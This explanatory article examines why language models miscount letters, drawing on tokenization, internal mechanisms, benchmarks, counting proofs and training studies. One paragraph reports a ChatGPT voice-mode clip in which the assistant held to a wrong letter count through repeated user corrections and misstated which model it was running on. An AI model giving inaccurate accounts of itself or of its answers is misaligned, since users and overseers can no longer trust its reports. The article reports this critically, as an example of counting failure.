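# What counting errors and failed recall show about how language models store knowledge

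## How a language model reads text, computes an answer and holds facts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds a likely piece to the passage, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are millions or billions of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the program to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, with further training in answering questions.

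Models that do well on hard benchmarks still fail at tasks that look trivial. Rabe, Clymo and Dong recount in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) that when users asked how many r's "strawberry" contains, even the largest models for a time answered two instead of three. Models also misstate dates and fail to produce facts that their training text contained. These errors are useful to researchers because nobody disputes the right answer, so researchers can ask whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it but didn't use it. Asking that properly requires some understanding of how models work.

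### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds its list of tokens from letter sequences that occur often. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, gives the usual length of that list as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

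GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these pieces as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717 (legoktm, 2024, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*). The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's.

A space before a word, a capital letter or a bracket can also change how the word is split into tokens. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across a short list of variants of "strawberry", and "apple" appears in 11 different forms in GPT-4's list of tokens. A model therefore has to learn the same spelling many times. What it learns does not carry over to other models because, as OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* explains, different models use different encodings.

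### From tokens to the next token

In the example prompt "strawberry has this many r's:", the word "strawberry" comes first because a space before it would change how it is split into tokens. The model uses each token's number to look up one row in a large table of weights. That row, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is called the token's embedding and becomes the starting vector at the token's position. In the largest model that Rabe and colleagues trained, which has 918 million weights and is small by current standards, each vector has 1,536 numbers.

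The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 25 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), and neither replaces the vector at a position. They add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, which, leaving out a rescaling step, come to this:

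vector after attention = vector so far + attention output

vector after MLP = vector after attention + MLP output

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every component takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence as a proposition: components can pass anything on only through this stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part consists of several heads. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. It cannot use later positions. In the example, the vectors at "str", "aw" and "berry" cannot depend on the question, which comes after them, so any spelling information they carry was computed without using the question.

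The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix: MLP(x) = f(x·W_in)·W_out. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), many researchers interpret this form as a store of keys and values.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the output head turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token t is e^s(t) divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. Because every layer only adds to the stream, each token's score is a sum, with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer is "3" and that the tokens "3" and "2" start with equal scores. Some attention heads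 put "3" two points ahead, and then an MLP near the end lowers "3" by three points relative to "2". The token "2" finishes one point ahead, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "3", and the output doesn't reveal that some heads contributed towards the right answer.

The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Many current models use this loop to write intermediate text, called thinking or chain of thought, before the final answer. A single run has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of successive steps, but the model can write down a partial result, which the next run takes as input.

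A model's weights stay fixed after training, while the model computes new vectors for every prompt. The knowledge it can use to answer without search or documents, called parametric knowledge, must therefore come from the weights. The weights contain no readable list of facts, so researchers have to infer what is stored there from the model's answers or from the vectors that the weights produce.

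### Tools for looking inside

Four tools recur in this research, and two prompts from *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) illustrate all of them. The first prompt is "The number of a's in apple is", and the answer is 1. The second replaces "apple" with "ada", and the answer is 2.

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a count, from a language model's internal vectors. They collect vectors from many prompts like the one about "apple", fit the probe to the known counts and test it on words left out of the fitting. If the probe succeeds, the count can be read at that point in the model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

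The logit lens applies the output head directly to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. On the "apple" prompt, it shows at which layer the token "1" starts to score higher than "2", or drops below it again.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the matching vector from another, to see whether the answer changes. If copying a vector from the "apple" run into the "ada" run moves the answer from 2 towards 1, the count depends on something in that vector.

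Ablation switches off or distorts a component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the model then no longer answers 1 for "apple", the component contributed to the answer.

The last two are interventions, so they are better evidence of cause than a probe. But Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a model into states it never enters in ordinary use, and that later components sometimes compensate for a damaged one, making an important part look unnecessary.

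All four require access to a model's internal vectors, which developers of the best-known commercial systems do not give outsiders. Studies of models' internals therefore mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download and which tend to be smaller. Datta and colleagues worked with models of 2 to 9 billion weights. How far such results apply to the largest systems is an open question.

### Three tasks that look alike

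The questions "How many items are in this list?", "What is the capital of France?" and "How many r's are in strawberry?" can each be answered with a word or a digit, but they require a model to do quite different things.

Counting the items in a list is a computation on text in the prompt. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bracketed list containing "the", "quick", "brown" and "fox", for which the answer is 4. They distinguish this task from counting letters and from arithmetic. The model's weights have to supply a procedure for counting, but not any facts about the items.

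Asking for the capital of France is the opposite case. The prompt names the country but contains nothing from which the model could work out "Paris", so the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights. If training did not store it there, more processing will not help. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it under at least some conditions, and recall means producing it in answer to a question.

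Counting the letters in a word takes both recall and computation. GPT-4 reads "berry" as token 15717, and it has to recall that this token contains two r's much as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France. To count the r's in "strawberry", it then has to add the counts for the word's three tokens, 1, 0 and 2. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that a model maps each token directly to a vector with no further information attached, so it can learn the token's spelling only from what the training text happens to reveal.

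Language models evidently learn a good deal about spelling from their training text. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, placed words in a sentence unrelated to spelling (The word "cat" appears in this sentence) and trained probes on the vectors at the word's position. In all 16 open-weight models they tested, the probes identified the first, last and most frequent letters better than predictors given only surface properties of the word, such as its length and its unordered set of letters. Roughly 70% of that advantage was already present in the embedding, before the first layer.

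Word length behaved differently. Probes at the word's position predicted it no better than the surface predictors did. But at the end of a prompt that asked for the length and included three worked examples, the probes' accuracy was 38 percentage points above that baseline. So the models appear to store some facts about spelling with the token and to assemble others when asked. A wrong letter count alone therefore doesn't show whether retrieval or computation failed, whereas a wrong capital city points to retrieval and a wrong list count to computation.

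### Five places where an answer can be lost

Between the prompt and the written answer, things can go wrong in at least five places.

1. The input hides the information. The r's in "berry" disappear into a token number.
2. The fact was never stored. Barolo reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, so its training gave it no direct access to anything that happened later.
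3. The computation fails. The model has the 1, the 0 and the 2, and does not arrive at 3.
4. The stored fact is not reached. The model can reproduce it in one setting and fails to in another. Acharya and colleagues cite a benchmark called CUTE, on which models could spell their tokens but often failed to use the spelling when the task was to manipulate text.
5. The right result is present inside but not written out. A vector in some layer favours the correct token, and later layers put another one ahead.

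These problems can combine. Hiding the letters does no harm if the weights supply the spelling, so it affects letter counts only when the spelling is missing or out of reach. At least in principle, an unreached fact differs from an unwritten result because it never enters the residual stream for that prompt. An unwritten result does enter it, but the model outputs a competing answer instead.

The studies differ over which of the five applies. Zhang and colleagues argue for the hidden input. They had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, count the a's in random strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's. With ordinary strings, accuracy was 30.1% when the model answered directly and 45.7% when it counted in writing first. When they used punctuation to put each letter in its own token, those figures rose to 50.7% and 96.8%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the tokens, but their results are as much evidence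 for a problem in the computation, since even with one token per letter the model got about half the answers wrong when it didn't count in writing.

Rabe and colleagues addressed the same problem in the model's weights by building each token's spelling into its embedding. This small change more than doubled accuracy on a letter-counting test, from 12.6% to 27.4%, but nearly three quarters of the answers were still wrong.

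Other papers give tokenization a minor role. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that errors concentrate on letters that occur more than once in a word, and considers three explanations. Models may miss a double letter inside a token such as "berry", they may fail to add up counts across tokens, or they may favour the answers 0 and 1 because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. The paper concludes that the main problem is counting itself, but the concentration on repeated letters would fit any of the three explanations, and the first is about tokenization. *CharBench* (2025), a test set for character-level tasks, also plays down tokenization because other properties correlate more strongly with performance. Such correlations can show whether an awkward split makes a word harder than a convenient one, but not how the model would have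 done if it had seen the individual letters. Zhang and colleagues tested that, though only on artificial strings.

Two studies from 2026 place the loss of the correct answer late in the model's computation. Datta and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers often contain the correct letter count, and that a few components in the last layers, mainly MLPs, lower its score. Ait Hou and colleagues found something similar for list lengths. When the seven models in their main comparison gave a wrong length, a linear probe could still read the true one from the residual stream in 85% to 96% of cases. Their results also count against the explanation that the input is hidden from the model, at least for this task, because every model did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item.

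Models can make different kinds of errors on the same task. When asked to count the items in the same lists, Qwen 2.5 32B often gave a nearby even number if the correct count was odd, while 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors on lists of common words were too low.

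## Counting errors seen in products and benchmarks

In late May 2026, Google Search users noticed that AI Overviews, the short answers that a language model writes above the search results, counted two p's in "Google". *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* (Shrivastava) relays further examples from a TechCrunch report, including one r in "poop". *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) adds two m's in "Gemini" and an o in "Gmail". According to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, its reporter got the two-p answer in Chrome. The answer later disappeared there but still appeared in Firefox. A Google spokesperson quoted in Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'* calls counting within words "a known challenge for LLMs" and says that the company is working on a fix.

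*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip posted on September 13 by a content creator known as Husk, who asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's "seventeen" contains. The assistant answered three, then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, and still answered three each time Husk corrected it. It had also named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a stronger model but hadn't done so in the clip. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger the handover, and the employee called that a good point.

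These cases show that widely used products still miscounted letters in 2026. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people post the failures and not the correct answers. They are also poor evidence about any particular model, because one product can draw on several models, and in the September clip the assistant appears to have misstated which one was running.

The answers do show that a model can get a letter count right and the spelling wrong, or the reverse. Shrivastava mentions an overview that correctly found one p in "Trump" but spelled the name "Trpum". Financial Express describes an overview that spelled "journalism" correctly but gave it two d's. Shrivastava reports a misspelling, "journadism", so the two outlets may have seen different answers. In the "seventeen" clip, the letters were already in the conversation, one by one, when the assistant repeated its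 count. Hidden letters are therefore a weak explanation for the later answers, although a voice model may represent its own speech differently from written text. The first wrong answer may also have influenced the later ones, since a model takes the earlier conversation as input.

### How often models miscount

Benchmarks can measure how often models make these errors, which anecdotes can't. *CharBench*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, takes 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection. It inserts them into four kinds of fixed question, such as how many times "s" appears in "mississippi" or the position of the last "n" in "cinnamon". A short program computes the right answers. The seven models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and none used thinking. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, did best overall.

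| Task in *CharBench* | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the distinct letters | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Locate a letter's first occurrence | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Locate a letter's last occurrence | 63.1% | 32.4% |

The "strawberry" question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks, but the scores for that task may overstate how well models count. Accuracy fell as the true number of occurrences rose, and models tended to undercount. A model that usually answers "1" will score well on any test in which most letters occur once.

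Datta and colleagues found such a habit in small models. On their test, where random guessing would score 33%, the Gemma and Qwen models gave one fixed answer most of the time, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Both patterns produced accuracy close to guessing. A similar habit may explain an odd result in *CharBench*. Mistral-7B scored 71.7% on counting a letter, ten points above a Llama model ten times its size, but did worse than that model on the other three tasks. Of the seven models, Mistral also had the strongest negative correlation between accuracy and the true count, which would be expected if it favoured low numbers.

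*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also published at AAAI, added a human comparison and two more languages. Its benchmark has 35,927 questions in ten tasks, in English, Chinese and Korean. Three native speakers of each language answered a sample of 200 questions per task. One task is to count the parts of a written unit, meaning the letters in an English word, the components in a Chinese character or the individual letters in a Korean syllable block. People scored 98.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.7%, OpenAI's o3 75.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 56.4% and GPT-4o 40.5%.

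GPT-4o's low score here is consistent with its 89.5% on *CharBench*, because the TASE figure pools three languages and most models did best in English. Over all ten tasks, o3 scored 86.7% in English, not far below the human 91.5%, but only 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean. The overall gap between o3 and people is less certain, because o3 averages 65.6% in the breakdown by task but 74.6% in the breakdown by language. People average roughly 90% in both.

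The newest scores come from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, preprint, October 2026), which tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Its counting task asks for the length of a string, not how often a letter occurs in it. With four worked examples in the prompt and no thinking, the Qwen 3.5 models got 69.8% right at 2 billion weights, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Most of the larger models also scored above 90% on detecting whether a letter occurs in a string, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings.

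An open model that a well-equipped individual can run now gives the length of a short string correctly about 19 times in 20. The same models failed almost completely when they had to copy out the passage between two given character positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, was right in 6.75% of cases. The English texts averaged 2,128 characters, and miscounting by a single character makes the answer wrong.

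None of these three benchmarks includes GPT-6 or any other closed model released in 2026. The *CharBench* figures are for systems from 2024, and the best closed models in TASE date from 2025, so neither benchmark measures the current error rate of ChatGPT or Google's overviews.

### What thinking and code change

A thinking model can spell a word out before it answers, giving each letter its own token, and then count the letters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this kind of procedure helps with practical tasks that depend on single characters. The benchmark, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July, has ten tasks and 1,700 questions. For example, models have to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes and deletions, or find a winning line of five stones on a Gomoku board drawn in characters. The benchmark has no plain letter-counting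 score, but Hou and colleagues kept the reasoning in each task simple so that most of the difficulty would lie in handling the characters.

Two comparisons are informative. One is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built on the same base. The other is between low and high amounts of thinking in OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Task in *SubTokenTest* | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
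|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Judge diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% | 94% |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% | 91% |
| Align the columns of a table | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% | 36% |

The two o4-mini columns are clearer evidence because only the amount of thinking differs. More thinking helped on every task in the table, but it used more tokens. For the Gomoku questions, o4-mini generated about 2,100 tokens per answer on the low setting and about 13,000 on the high one. Hou and colleagues suggest that a thinking model with too small a token budget makes the same kinds of errors as a model without thinking.

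Models that think before answering still failed at some tasks. DeepSeek-R1 aligned fewer tables than DeepSeek-V3 although it wrote about 36 times as much, and GPT-5 aligned just over a third of them. On ciphers, GPT-5 produced exactly the right text in only 40% of cases. Its outputs had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, where 1 is identical, so most failures were probably a few slips in a long answer.

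Reasoning helped small models less, and sometimes made them worse. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs did worse on most tasks than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. When Hou and colleagues forced it to think for a set number of tokens while converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences, its results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The effect was also uneven when Zhao and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step. The average over their ten tasks rose from 24.6% to 37.3% for OpenAI's o1-mini, but only from 16.3% to 16.4% for doubao-lite, a small commercial model.

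Thinking can make a model less accurate on tasks it already does well. Larni and colleagues report that Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion weights, correctly distinguished palindromes from non-palindromes 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% of the time with it. Gemma 4 scored almost the same either way on the tasks it had nearly mastered.

These results make the "seventeen" clip less surprising. A question about the letters in a word takes a language model more steps than its apparent simplicity suggests. Spoken conversation needs fast replies, and a product that hands over only difficult-looking questions to a slower, stronger model could easily misjudge this one, although OpenAI's employee did not say what determines when the voice mode does this.

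A model with access to a code interpreter can also avoid the problem by running a program. As *CharBench* points out, "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" translates directly into one line of code, count('r', 'strawberry'). The program works on characters, so tokenization doesn't affect the count, and the model only has to copy the word and the letter correctly. *CharBench* does not score models with such a tool, so its results, like those of any test of unaided answers, may understate what a product with code can do.

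### How far tokenization explains the errors

Press coverage of Google's errors mostly blamed tokenization, as many researchers do. The best-known experimental support is a 2024 study by Zhang, Cao and You, in which accuracy varied by up to 80 percent depending on how the text was split into tokens. The study used artificial strings and models that are now old.

*CharBench* also objects to separating letters with punctuation, because the extra characters add noise, lengthen the input and make it unlike the text on which the model was trained. These are good reasons not to compare the scores directly. But all three effects should make counting harder, and accuracy went up, so they can't easily explain the gain. Separating the letters evidently helped GPT-4o-mini, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the trouble with ordinary words comes from their letters not being separated.

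TASE gives similar evidence. When counting how often a whole unit, such as a word, occurred in a text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% and o3 scored 96.4%, both above the human score of 89.1%. When counting the parts inside a unit, the models fell to 77.7% and 75.5%, while people rose to 98.2%. A general inability to count would not produce this pattern. But the questions also differ in other ways, and a model may have seen less text about the components of Chinese characters.

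For ordinary English words, *CharBench* correlated correctness with properties of each word and its tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. When GPT-4o counted how often a letter occurred in a word, the correlation was 0.01 for the number of tokens, −0.10 for the length of the word and −0.34 for the true number of occurrences. GPT-4o tended to make more errors when the letter occurred more often, and the number of tokens had almost no linear relation to correctness.

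When the task was to locate a letter, by contrast, GPT-4o's errors were most closely tied to the length of the token containing the letter. GPT-4o found the position less often when the token was longer, with correlations of about −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. In several weaker models, the letter's position in the word mattered more. These relations are modest, since a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in correctness.

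The difference between the tasks may arise because locating a letter requires knowing more about the tokens than counting letters does. Suppose a tokenizer splits "cinnamon" into "c" and "innamon". To count the n's, a model needs to know only that the first piece contains none and the second contains three. To locate the last n, it needs to know the order of the letters in "innamon" and the length of every piece before it. The longer a token is, the more of that order the model must recall from its weights. Tokenization may therefore mainly impair knowledge of position, and a conclusion about letter counting doesn't necessarily apply to spelling in general.

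Larni and colleagues attribute the errors more firmly to tokenization, but their evidence only partly supports this. Without thinking, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens are usually also longer, and *CharBench* found that longer words are harder in all its tasks. Single-token words were also the easiest to measure, when they should be the hardest if tokens hide letters, as the popular explanation holds. The models may have learned the lengths of common short words.

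Their comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is more convincing. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 in English, which leaves fewer letters hidden inside each token. Of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and settings, 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Familiarity would have favoured the English words. Still, most comparisons showed no clear difference. Visible letters may not fully explain the rest, because random strings also make list items easier to count, and that task doesn't depend on the letters inside each item.

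## What theory and training experiments say about counting

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have difficulty counting even when every item has its own token. The difficulty begins with attention, which averages vectors instead of adding them.

Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens, 3 of which are "cat", and an attention head gives all 10 the same weight. If one number in each token's vector is 1 for "cat" and 0 for any other word, the head's output for that number is 3/10, or 0.3. The output is also 0.3 for 30 cats among 100 tokens, so it reflects the proportion of cats but not their number. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that repeating a whole sequence doubles every count in it and leaves every average unchanged. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024)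 includes a proof that, for the same reason, a transformer cannot distinguish "10" from "1100" if it has no information about positions and lets every token attend to every other.

Real language models have information about positions. A model that can work out the length of the prompt can multiply 0.3 by that length, whether it is 10 or 100, but the multiplication is an extra step.

A fixed token at the start of the prompt gives the model another way to count. Suppose the head gives equal weight to the start token and to each "cat", and none to anything else. With k cats, the cats together receive k/(k+1) of the attention, which depends only on k. Three cats give 0.750 and four give 0.800, which are easy to separate. But 30 cats give 0.9677 and 31 give 0.9688. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart, nearly four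 times the difference between those two results. Both therefore round to the same number. The lowest two counts for which this happens are 18 and 19.

Rounding does not rule out counting. The start token's own share, 1/(k+1), carries the same information, and bfloat16 is finer near zero, so 1/31 and 1/32 remain distinct. But the values for large counts are still much closer together than those for small counts, and later parts of the network have to correct for this uneven spacing.

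### What the proofs establish

Yehudai and colleagues analyse a task in which the network has to report how many times the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. The result depends on the number of different tokens (m), the number of values in each vector (d), and the length of the sequence (n).

If the embedding dimension d is at least as large as the vocabulary size m, every token can have its own coordinate. Equal attention to all tokens then yields a histogram of the sequence, up to a factor of the sequence length n, and an MLP can read the required count from it. One layer with one head and an MLP of width d can provably count perfectly this way at any length. If m is at least 2d, the tokens' vectors have to overlap, and for some inputs the histogram is wrong by an amount that grows at least as fast as √n. A different construction handles large vocabularies by attending only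 to matching tokens. With k matches, each receives a weight of 1/k, and the MLP has to turn 1/k back into k. Doing so precisely enough requires an MLP whose width grows in proportion to n.

Their most general theorem covers any number of layers. For some sequence made up of N copies of one token and a final token to count,

error ≥ N/2 − C·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where R is the maximum length of an embedding and C limits how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. The proof uses the two tokens with the most similar embeddings, say "cat" and "dog". The sequence "cat, cat, …, cat" followed by "cat" has the answer N + 1, while "dog, dog, …, dog" followed by "cat" has the answer 1. If the embeddings are close and C is small, the network's two outputs are also close, so at least one of them must be wrong by nearly N/2. A larger vocabulary pushes some pair of embeddings closer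 together, and a larger d makes room for them.

This bound is weak at the sizes of real models. With 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.0028, so the subtracted term is about 355 times C·R. Even if C·R were only 1, the theorem would rule out nothing for N below about 710, and C can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem shows that something in the network has to grow along with the counts, but not that a current model can't count 30 cats.

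In their October preprint, *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed the vocabulary problem to study averaging by itself. They considered a single attention head that counts the spaces in a text of at most L characters. All letters share one symbol, and an end marker attends to the whole text. The network has no MLP or position information, and its query, key and value matrices stay fixed during training. A weighted sum turns the head's output into a number, and rounding gives the count.

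The end marker works like the start token above, but it can have more weight. If its weight is γ times that of one space, then n spaces with no letters give the value n/(n + γ). With γ = 10,000, the values for 3 and 4 spaces differ by 0.0000999, and those for 30 and 31 by 0.0000994. The steps are now almost equal, so multiplying by 10,000 gives 29.91 for 30 spaces, which rounds correctly. The drawback is that γ must grow quickly with the length of the count. In the construction by Shaffy and colleagues, counting to L requires a γ of 2L², which is 20,000 for 100 spaces.

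One measure of how hard it is for a model to count is the smallest limit on the length, or norm, of every trainable vector that still permits correct counting. This limit depends on layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a common length, and on whether training can then stretch or shrink each coordinate (a learned gain).

| Attention and normalization | Norm needed to count to L | If L doubles |
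|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (no division by the total weight), no normalization | constant | unchanged |
| Standard attention, normalization after it with learned gain | grows as L^(3/4) | × 1.7 |
| Standard attention, no normalization | grows as L | × 2 |
| Standard attention, normalization before it with learned gain | grows as L | × 2 |
| Standard attention, normalization after it without gain | grows as L^(3/2) | × 2.8 |
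| Standard attention, normalization before it without gain | no norm suffices beyond a length of order e^√d | – |

The second row surprised Shaffy and colleagues because normalization discards a vector's magnitude, which might seem to make counting harder. But normalization also distorts the steps between counts less than standard attention does. When the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the end marker, the divisor rises by 10% in standard attention but by only 0.5% in normalization.

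A language model's output head scores tokens instead of rounding a number. Shaffy and colleagues also analyse a read-out of this kind, with one score per possible count. They find that all the norms can stay bounded, because the read-out only has to keep neighbouring counts apart, not space them evenly. However, it needs a separate vector for every count, and the right count's lead in score shrinks as L grows. In the networks they trained, the smallest lead fell from about 0.001 at L = 100 to about 0.000001 at L = 1,000. For language models that write a number as one token, this result is probably more relevant than the growth rates in the table.

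A proof that suitable weights exist is little evidence that training will find them. With a norm limit of 3,000 and a learned gain, the networks that Shaffy and colleagues trained counted to 10,000, although their construction guarantees correct counts up to 86,535. The same caution applies to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025), which proves that transformers can express any counting property built from polynomial inequalities, such as whether the square of one token's count exceeds the product of two other tokens' counts.

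Impossibility proofs hold only under their assumptions. The cap in the table's last row disappears if the network can learn its query and key matrices. Even with the cap, e^√d is about 55 for vectors of 16 numbers but more than 10^27 for vectors of 4,096. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes another limit, for networks that add one to an internal counter in each layer. Such a network can count only about as high as it has layers. Shaffy and colleagues note that the limit applies only to that way of counting.

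None of these limits explains a wrong answer about "strawberry". The word has only ten letters, a model's vectors have far more coordinates than the alphabet has letters, and even the simple head with a start token produces different values for two r's and three (0.667 and 0.750). The theory is more useful for long lists, where it gives a reason to expect more errors as the count grows.

### Counting past the training examples

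Training experiments can test whether a network learns to count or only learns the answers up to some number. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers of one to four layers to write a running count, so that the input "a a a" gives "1 2 3". The training sequences had up to 50 a's, and the test sequences had 51 to 100.

In the simplest version, no model got anything right beyond 50, which isn't surprising because the training data never required the output "51". Chang and Bisk therefore added the list of numbers up to 100 to the training data. The models then recited the list perfectly, including 51 after 50, but they still scored 0% on the longer sequences because they could not apply "51" to a row of 51 a's.

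A better design let the count start anywhere. A sequence that opens with "20" continues with 21, 22 and so on, so training covers all the numbers up to 100 even though no sequence contains more than 50 a's. Success now depended on how the network represents positions. A four-layer model with rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, reached 98.9% on the longer sequences. Four-layer models with other methods, or none, scored between 46% and 84%. These scores are the best of five runs, so they overstate typical performance. Even the rotary model failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training.

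No method of representing positions worked best on every task. When the task was to keep separate counts for ten kinds of token, the rotary model scored 52.5% on longer sequences, while the other four-layer models scored 98% or more. Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, did much better. A single-layer LSTM, a design from 1997, generalized perfectly on all the tasks. Such a network can easily add one at each step, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and can build on an earlier result only in a later layer.

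Yehudai and colleagues found a similar failure in small transformers trained on sequences of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32. The error rose steeply as soon as the test sequences were longer. In separate runs with up to 512 different tokens, the models did worse as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. Larger vectors, more layers and more heads all delayed the decline. They describe this as a sharp transition at d = m, where the vector size equals the vocabulary size, but they also describe the curves as declining steadily, which supports the idea of crowding better than it supports an exact threshold.

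Yehudai and colleagues also asked four pretrained models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights for immediate answers. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 became far less accurate as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors, which the researchers attribute to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training data because the models also differ in other ways. But if the data does explain the difference, that counts against the researchers' stronger conclusion that the architecture causes the failure rather than poor training, because models with broadly the same architecture performed very differently over the lengths tested.

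### Learning the letters inside tokens

Letter counts also depend on spelling, and two training experiments examine how models learn it. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) built an artificial language in which every word is a single token made of 4, 6 or 8 random characters, with vocabularies ranging from 256 to 32,768 words. They trained models on 19 tasks using sentences of 16 words. Twelve of the tasks, such as deleting a given letter or writing each word backwards, required spelling, while the other seven, such as reversing the order of the words, did not. None involved counting, so a failure on the spelling tasks can't be due to the averaging problem.

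The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Cosma and colleagues record the training step at which it first exceeded 0.5%, and compare ordinary models with models that have an extra module of 1 million weights through which each token can attend to its own characters. With 8,192 words of four characters, the results were:

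| Weights in the main model | Ordinary model | With character module |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 steps |
| 45 million | 180,000 steps | 53,000 steps |
| 150 million | 81,000 steps | 20,000 steps |

So the smallest model with the module reached that point about as early as an ordinary model roughly 14 times its size. With twice the vocabulary, the ordinary model with 45 million weights needed 260,000 steps instead of 180,000.

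Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with a theory of how networks learn the properties of concepts. The model gradually learns links between tokens and letters, and its performance jumps once there are enough links to connect the whole system. The theory predicts that the required number of steps grows with the square root of the vocabulary size times the word length. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the steps by about 1.41, and the observed factor was 1.44. They conclude that learning which letters a token contains is the same kind of process as learning other facts. Spelling is unusually hard to learn because people rarely write down which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them.

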